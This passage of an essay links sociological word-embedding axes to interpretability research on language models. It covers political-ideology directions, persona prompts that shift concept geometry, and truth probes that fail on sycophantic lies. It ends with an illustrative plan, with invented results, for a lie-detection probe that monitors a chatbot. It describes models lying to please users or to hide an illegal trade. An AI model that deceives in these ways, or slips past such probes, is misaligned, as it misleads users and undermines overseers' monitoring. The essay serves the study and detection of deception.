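The results for news outlets are better evidence that the direction reflects more than memorised politicians' names. Kim and colleagues prompted the models to write as outlets such as Fox News and NBC, then used the weights they had fitted on politicians to predict each outlet's slant. For Llama-2, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.798 with a published rating of the outlets' slant. They could also make a model's text more liberal or more conservative by adding the direction to the heads' outputs while the model was writing.

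Others have since extended or challenged this work. Zhang, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered a model along the same kind of directions to test whether this affects its behaviour in other tasks, such as detecting political bias. Nourji (2026) asked whether the heads that predict ideology in Congress also predict it in the European Parliament. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, objected that a single political axis can mix several concepts, and used several dimensions instead. For example, a libertarian who sides with conservatives on taxes and with liberals on drugs would score near the middle of a single axis, alongside people with moderate views on both.

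Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, looked for political frames, which are broader than positions on issues. The linguist George Lakoff argues that people understand the nation as a family, some with a strict father and others with a nurturing parent, and that their politics follow from this. Asghari and Nenno had models write stories that evoke one frame or the other, and found single coordinates of the activations that correlated strongly with the frames. They used only 117 texts, a fifth of them kept for testing, and call the study exploratory. A single coordinate is also a special case of a semantic axis, which can combine all the coordinates, so a frame could have a clear direction even if no one coordinate captured it.

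### Personas that turn the axes

Since activations change with the prompt, the angle between two axes may change too. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested this with one-sentence instructions. They told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to respond as an American liberal Democrat, an American conservative Republican or a helpful AI assistant, or gave it no instruction. In each condition, they built 33 axes and projected 9,493 common words onto them, using the activation at the last token of each prompt.

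Without an instruction, a word's position between liberal and conservative was almost uncorrelated with its position between good and bad (r = 0.02). Words nearer the liberal end were also nearer the good end under the liberal persona (r = 0.75), as were words nearer the conservative end under the conservative persona (r = 0.79). The angles between the axes changed in the same way.

| Ends of the two axes | Cosine, liberal persona | Cosine, conservative persona |
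|---|---|---|
| liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| soft and good | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| soft and strong | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| soft and liberal | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Seven more models from four families changed in similar ways. The researchers subtracted the conservative cosine from the liberal one for each of the 528 pairs of axes, and these differences correlated at 0.84 on average between models.

For sociologists who want to compare two groups, a prompt could replace the large corpus that word2vec needs from each. Kozlowski and colleagues checked this against the older method by training separate word2vec models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, then calculating the same 528 differences. These correlated with the language models' differences at 0.64 on average. This is substantial for such different methods, but the 32 pairs that involve the liberal–conservative axis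 changed by far the most and may account for much of it. The easiest difference to reproduce is that each side thinks well of itself. The comparison also needed texts from both sides, so it can't show that a persona is accurate for a group that has left few texts.

Steering also tested whether a persona changes how concepts relate in the model. If it does, the angles between concepts under that persona should predict its steering spillover better than another persona's angles do.

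| Angles used for the prediction | Correlation with spillover, liberal persona | Correlation with spillover, conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The persona's own | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant's | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona's | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The order is as predicted, but even the opposite persona's angles predict spillover fairly well, because most of the geometry stays the same. Kindness, for example, is close to goodness for both personas. More direct evidence is that the differences between the two personas' angles predicted the differences in their spillover, with a correlation of 0.69. Averaging the activations over the whole prompt instead of taking the last token gave a nearly identical pattern, but the differences were about half as big.

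Kozlowski and colleagues then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of an activation's numbers, to tell true statements from false ones and acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. They trained the probes only on uncontroversial examples, with no persona. On new examples of the same kind, the probes were right at least 94% of the time. Personas made little difference, except that one truth probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. On controversial subjects, the probes' results depended on the persona. For actions that conservatives usually defend, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

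The probes may have measured whether the model was about to agree with a statement, rather than truth or morality. They are applied at the last token before the answer, when the model may already have computed whether it will agree. The training examples could not separate agreement from truth because the two coincide on uncontroversial subjects. The results on climate change are consistent with this explanation. The model rarely denied climate change even when told to be a conservative, and the truth probes still classified many conservative claims as untrue under that persona. Testing the probes on statements to which the model must knowingly give a false answer would help distinguish agreement from truth.

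## What interpretability researchers could take from this work

A probe meant to detect truth may track agreement instead. Sociologists have had a similar problem with a test of prejudice that measured how rare a name was. Interpretability researchers could borrow some of sociologists' checks, because the two fields build directions in nearly the same way. Kozlowski and Boutyline used pairs of opposed words, and engineers who want to steer a model often use pairs of texts, such as honest and deceptive answers. As Ma and Wolfinger point out in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), this method assumes that a single vector leads straight from deception to honesty.

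### Evidence from outside the training data

Sociologists usually compared a direction with ratings from people who had no part in choosing its word pairs. Interpretability researchers more often build the direction from one part of a labelled dataset and test it on the rest. This test detects a probe that has memorised its examples, but not a flaw that both parts of the dataset share.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) show how much such a test can miss. They trained probes on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to tell true statements from false ones. The statements covered five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction (such as who carried the ring in Tolkien) and ethics. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing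 gives 0.5. Each probe scored above 0.95 on new statements of the kind it was trained on and did well on the other four kinds.

They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked the model exam questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. Then they asked the same questions again, adding an invented user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. The probes scored only about 0.55 on these lies. A researcher who had tested the probes only on more statements like those they were trained on would have reported an almost perfect truth direction.

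Ratings of words would not have revealed this failure. Ratings on honest–dishonest and kind–cruel were highly correlated in Osgood's wartime surveys, so a direction that mixed honesty with kindness could match people's ratings very well. Kozlowski and Boutyline left trustworthy–untrustworthy out of their analysis because it was too similar to true–untrue. Ratings are a good standard for qualities that depend on people's judgments, such as beauty or politeness. For honesty, independent evidence has to come from what the model does in situations unlike those in the training pairs.

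### How much the pairs matter

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans drew random selections from their word pairs to see how much the result depended on which pairs they used, and Antoniak and Mimno compared six published word lists. Interpretability researchers often have far more examples. Ying and colleagues used about 1,200 statements for most kinds of truth and 4,000 for ethics, so the quirks of single statements should largely cancel out, but quirks that all the statements share would remain. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the statements for every kind except ethics, and its false statements may also differ from its true ones in style.

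The researcher also chooses a layer, a type of probe and a way of combining the tokens. Ying and colleagues compared many combinations and kept the one whose probes transferred best among the five kinds of truth. This probably makes transfer among those kinds look slightly better than it is. Kozlowski and Boutyline report that their four prompts performed similarly and that using only the last token gave consistent results. Researchers could also rebuild the direction from random selections of pairs and publish the range of results. This would take little work, because the model doesn't have to change.

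Arseniev-Koehler and Foster trained 25 embeddings to see which results were stable, but few people could afford to do the same with a 70-billion-parameter model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) used four small models of up to 410 million parameters, each available in nine versions with different random starting values. Attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at about the same stage of training in every version, but their positions in the model varied considerably more. If directions behave the same way, an honesty direction found in one layer of one model may not exist in the same layer of another.

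### Hierarchies that also appear in nonsense

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a geometric pattern means little until researchers have checked whether it also appears in meaningless data. Sociologists ran this check only occasionally, as when Boutyline and Johnston added random word pairs to a list.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, wanted to represent concepts that have no opposite, such as being an animal. They looked for a vector **a** that has the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with every other word. Adding **a** to the model's final vector for a text should then make an animal word more likely to come next without favouring "dog" over "cat". If **m** is the corresponding vector for mammals, their theory predicts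 that

**a** · (**m** − **a**) = 0

because making a text more about animals should not favour mammals over birds. A category with several values becomes a polytope, a figure with one corner for each value. Mammal, bird and fish, for example, form a triangle.

They tested this on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, using Gemma's output word vectors after whitening. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words' dot products with that vector were close to the predicted value, while those of random words were near zero. The cosine between **a** and **m** − **a** was also close to zero, as were the cosines for other such pairs.

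Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the published code on categories that should not have this structure. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, includes one nonsense category with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" and another with "sandwich", "yo-yo" and "plank". These categories also produced right angles and polytopes, as did random vectors from an untrained model. Joy and sadness were at a right angle too, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Golechha and colleagues call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

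Part of the explanation is that the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is about 1/√n, or 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening then pushes the word vectors further towards right angles. A version of their example with six words shows what follows. Let the words have vectors **a** to **f**, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Call the first three words "bleggs", and call the first of these a "lant". The average vector for bleggs is **p** = (**a** + **b** + **c**)/3, and

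**p** · (**a** − **p**) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The hierarchy is orthogonal even though its categories are meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors, which would give −2 here, but averaging them fits Park's definition.) Polytopes are just as easy to get, because three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random points almost never do.

Park and colleagues had tried to rule out such explanations. When they replaced each category's parent with a random one, the cosines moved far from zero, and they took this as evidence that the right angles were not a by-product of high dimensions. But high dimensions would also produce this shift. If a random parent **r** is at a right angle to **m** and has the same length, the cosine between **r** and **m** − **r** is −0.71.

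In a better control, the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words. The right angles remained, because every word on the mammal list is also on the animal list. The researchers then estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words. The right angles survived with the real vectors, but the cosine fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

This shows that animal words share a direction that can be recovered from a fresh sample of them. It is weaker evidence of hierarchy, because if every animal word has the same dot product with **a**, the average of any group of them does too. Animals whose names begin with B would therefore pass the test as well as mammals do. Categories that share a parent but few or no words, such as mammals and birds, provide stronger evidence. Their vectors were similar in Gemma, and the similarity disappeared after shuffling.

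The baseline for judging a cosine also has to resemble the data. In the activations that Ying and colleagues studied, most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in 8,192 dimensions but about 0.1 in 100, so a cosine of 0.05 that looks large against a baseline for the full space could easily arise by chance. Researchers could build a suitable baseline by splitting the same texts at random and computing a direction from each split. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made a comparison of this general kind. They found that sparse autoencoder directions that are active together also lie together far more than they would in a random geometry.

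### Angles that predict transfer

Many of the main findings of *The Geometry of Culture* were angles between concepts, such as the narrowing angle between education and wealth. Kozlowski and Boutyline say that interpretability researchers have mostly studied features in isolation. They suggest that if true–false, good–bad and safe–dangerous share a small subspace, monitoring them could become simpler. The overlap may also help the model. They cite a 1986 argument by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that overlapping representations let a network generalise from one concept to related ones.

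Ying and colleagues used angles to explain why some truth probes transfer and others don't. For two probes with weights **u** and **v**, they calculated

cos_Σ(**u**, **v**) = **u**ᵀΣ**v** / √( (**u**ᵀΣ**u**) (**v**ᵀΣ**v**) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts. Sociologists had measured the same thing when they correlated words' projections on two axes.

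The weighted cosine can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine. Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and that the probes are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is −0.6, so they appear to disagree. But their scores have a correlation of 96/104, or 0.92, because the second coordinate varies much less than the first. In the experiments, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

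The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because a probe trained on the test domain is almost always right there. Its scores are therefore a good substitute for the correct labels, and any probe that agrees with it must do well too. The calculation also needs labelled examples from the new domain, so researchers can use it to explain why a probe failed on sycophantic lies, but couldn't have used it to predict that failure without such lies to test.

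Researchers who report an angle also have to say what kind of vectors it compares. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, prove that the direction in which a model stores a feature can be nearly perpendicular to the direction from which a probe reads it. Suppose honest and dishonest texts differ by (1, 10) on average, but the second coordinate also varies enormously with the topic. Averaging the differences between paired texts gives the direction (1, 10), while a good probe ignores the second coordinate and has a direction close to (1, 0). The angle between them is 84 degrees, though both concern honesty. Garg and colleagues show that the two directions can't be nearly perpendicular if both vectors must have a length near 1.

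A right angle between two concepts can mislead too. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) warns that it doesn't make them causally independent inside the model.

### Whose honesty, and which kind

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans limited their conclusions to the people who wrote books. With a chatbot, it is harder to tell whose usage a direction reflects, because later training changes what the model learned from its corpus. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training, and afterwards scored 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. So the direction partly reflects choices by the company that trained the chatbot, and a persona in the prompt can change it again.

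The word "honesty" also covers several things, such as not lying and not deceiving. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on standard definitions in which lying means asserting something you don't believe and deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief.

| Case | Speaker utters something they don't believe | Speaker means to mislead |
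|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | yes | yes |
| Sincere mistake | no | no |
| Fiction or role play | yes | no |
| Misleading omission | no | yes |

A probe trained on true and false statements can't separate these cases. Ying and colleagues had a related difficulty when they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled the model's true statements as lies, because the user would expect false ones. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary truth, so it mostly ranked statements backwards. By the definitions in the table, a true statement in a game of pretending is hardly a lie, so part of this failure comes from the labels.

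Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, so a shared direction does exist, but training on one kind of truth does not find it. After removing four such general directions, the team still found others that predicted truth in one domain and performed near chance elsewhere. Sociologists treated wealth, status and cultivation as separate axes of class, and interpretability researchers could likewise report separate directions for factual truth, sycophancy and strategic deception.

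### Intervention, control tasks and layers

Interpretability researchers can test a direction by steering a model along it, which sociologists could not do with their finished vectors. The results so far suggest that a direction that predicts well may steer badly. When Ying and colleagues steered along directions specific to one domain, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The general direction predicted truth across all the domains, but steering along it slightly reduced the model's performance. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may have no causal effect on whether the model's answers are true.

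Kozlowski and Boutyline chose the strength of their push after trials showed that it affected the answers without making them incoherent. Their larger model responded far less to the same relative push, so a strength that works in one model may do little in another.

An average can also hide side effects. Park and colleagues added the direction from plant to animal to Gemma's final vectors. For a typical pair of words, this multiplied the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The odds of a reptile word against a mammal word barely changed on average, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of more than three in either direction. Side effects on single words were therefore common but cancelled out in the average. Because the direction is added after all the layers, its effect equals a dot product and is the same for every text.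 The result follows from the geometry, so it is not independent evidence that the model works this way.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, covers a check for probes called the control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, so that "dog" might be a 1 and "cat" a 0 wherever they occur, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising the words. Suppose a complex probe gets 95% right on the real task and 90% on the random one, while a simple probe gets 92% and 55%. The complex probe is more accurate on the real task, but the simple one is better evidence that the activations encode the concept, because its accuracy falls by 37 points on the random task instead of 5. Researchers who fit directions to human ratings in word embeddings could use the same check.

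Researchers can also see at which layer a distinction appears and whether it remains when the prompt changes. But each extra layer they test is another chance to find a good result by luck, so they should calculate the final score on data they did not use to choose the layer.

### Measuring a culture and explaining a computation

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans used word2vec to learn about the people who wrote the books it was trained on, so it didn't matter to them whether the model used the class axis. Interpretability researchers want to explain why a model produces its answers, so they need to know whether the model uses an axis they find in it.

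Suppose a model records how polite a text is in each of two coordinates, but its later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate could match human ratings of politeness perfectly, even though changing that coordinate would not affect the model's answers. A sociologist could use the second coordinate to measure politeness, but an engineer could not use it to make the model more polite.

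Williams and colleagues describe how the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this point about lie detectors, arguing that a state which carries information about truth counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with new datasets and interventions on the model.

A mismatch with human ratings also means different things in the two fields. For a sociologist, an axis for potency that doesn't match survey ratings is a poor measure of potency. But if an interpretability researcher finds that Gemma organises words by "vibrancy" where people use potency, that may be a true finding about Gemma. Keeping only directions that match human ratings would discard any concept the model uses but people don't.

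Interventions don't fully settle whether the model uses a direction either. Strong steering can move activations to values they never reach in normal use, so its success shows that a direction can affect the output but not that it usually does. Researchers can instead delete the direction and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it doesn't, the model may be using another copy of the information, as Gonen and Goldberg's work on gender would suggest. If it does, the deletion may have removed something that merely accompanies the concept. Williams and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Harding that one common deletion method can't distinguish these possibilities.

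### An honesty direction from pairs to report

Suppose a company wants a warning when its chatbot lies to please a user. Its researchers first define a lie as an answer that contradicts the answer the model gives without pressure. They ask each question without any context and record the answer. Then they ask it twice more, once with a user who suggests a different answer and once with a user who suggests the model's original answer. They keep the questions where the model agrees with both users, so that both responses show agreement but only the first is a lie.

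The team repeats this with lies told to reach a goal, such as hiding an illegal trade, and with several topics and writing styles. They build a direction from some kinds of lie and test it on the rest, using a layer they selected with other data. The table gives invented results for a direction built from lies told to reach a goal.

| Check | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| New goal-directed lies | AUROC 0.96 | It works on the kind of lie that built it |
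| The same, over 100 random selections of pairs | 0.93 to 0.97 | It depends little on particular pairs |
| Sycophantic lies | AUROC 0.57 | It misses the lies the company cares about |
| Probe trained on random labels for topics | 54% correct | It has not simply memorised the topics |
| Correlation of scores with a good–bad direction | 0.60 | It may partly track how pleasant the text is |
| Jokes and fiction that it flags as lies | 30% | It partly tracks falsehood, whoever is deceived |

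The result in the third row makes this direction unsuitable for the company's purpose, even if the first two results look good. The team adds sycophantic lies to the training pairs, adds jokes, fiction and honest mistakes as examples of truthfulness, and matches the lies and the truthful examples for pleasantness. It keeps another kind of lie out of training for a new test. Human raters then read a sample of conversations, including the model's answer without pressure, and say which answers they would call lies. If groups of raters disagree about white lies, the report should give each group's answers separately.

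The researchers test whether the model uses the direction by adding and subtracting it at several layers and counting how often the model returns to its original answer. They repeat the test with random directions of equal length and with a direction from sycophantic lies alone, because this more specific direction may steer the model better. They report both the average and the share of answers that moved the wrong way, and check whether accuracy on ordinary questions fell.

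The final report also has to turn the score into a rate of false alarms. Suppose the warning catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers, and that one answer in 200 is a lie. Among 10,000 answers, it would catch 40 of the 50 lies but also flag 199 honest answers, so only about one warning in six would be correct. The company might still use it to choose conversations for human review, but not to block answers automatically. The team should name the exact version of the chatbot it tested and repeat the checks after any further training, because that training could separate sycophantic lies from the others again.
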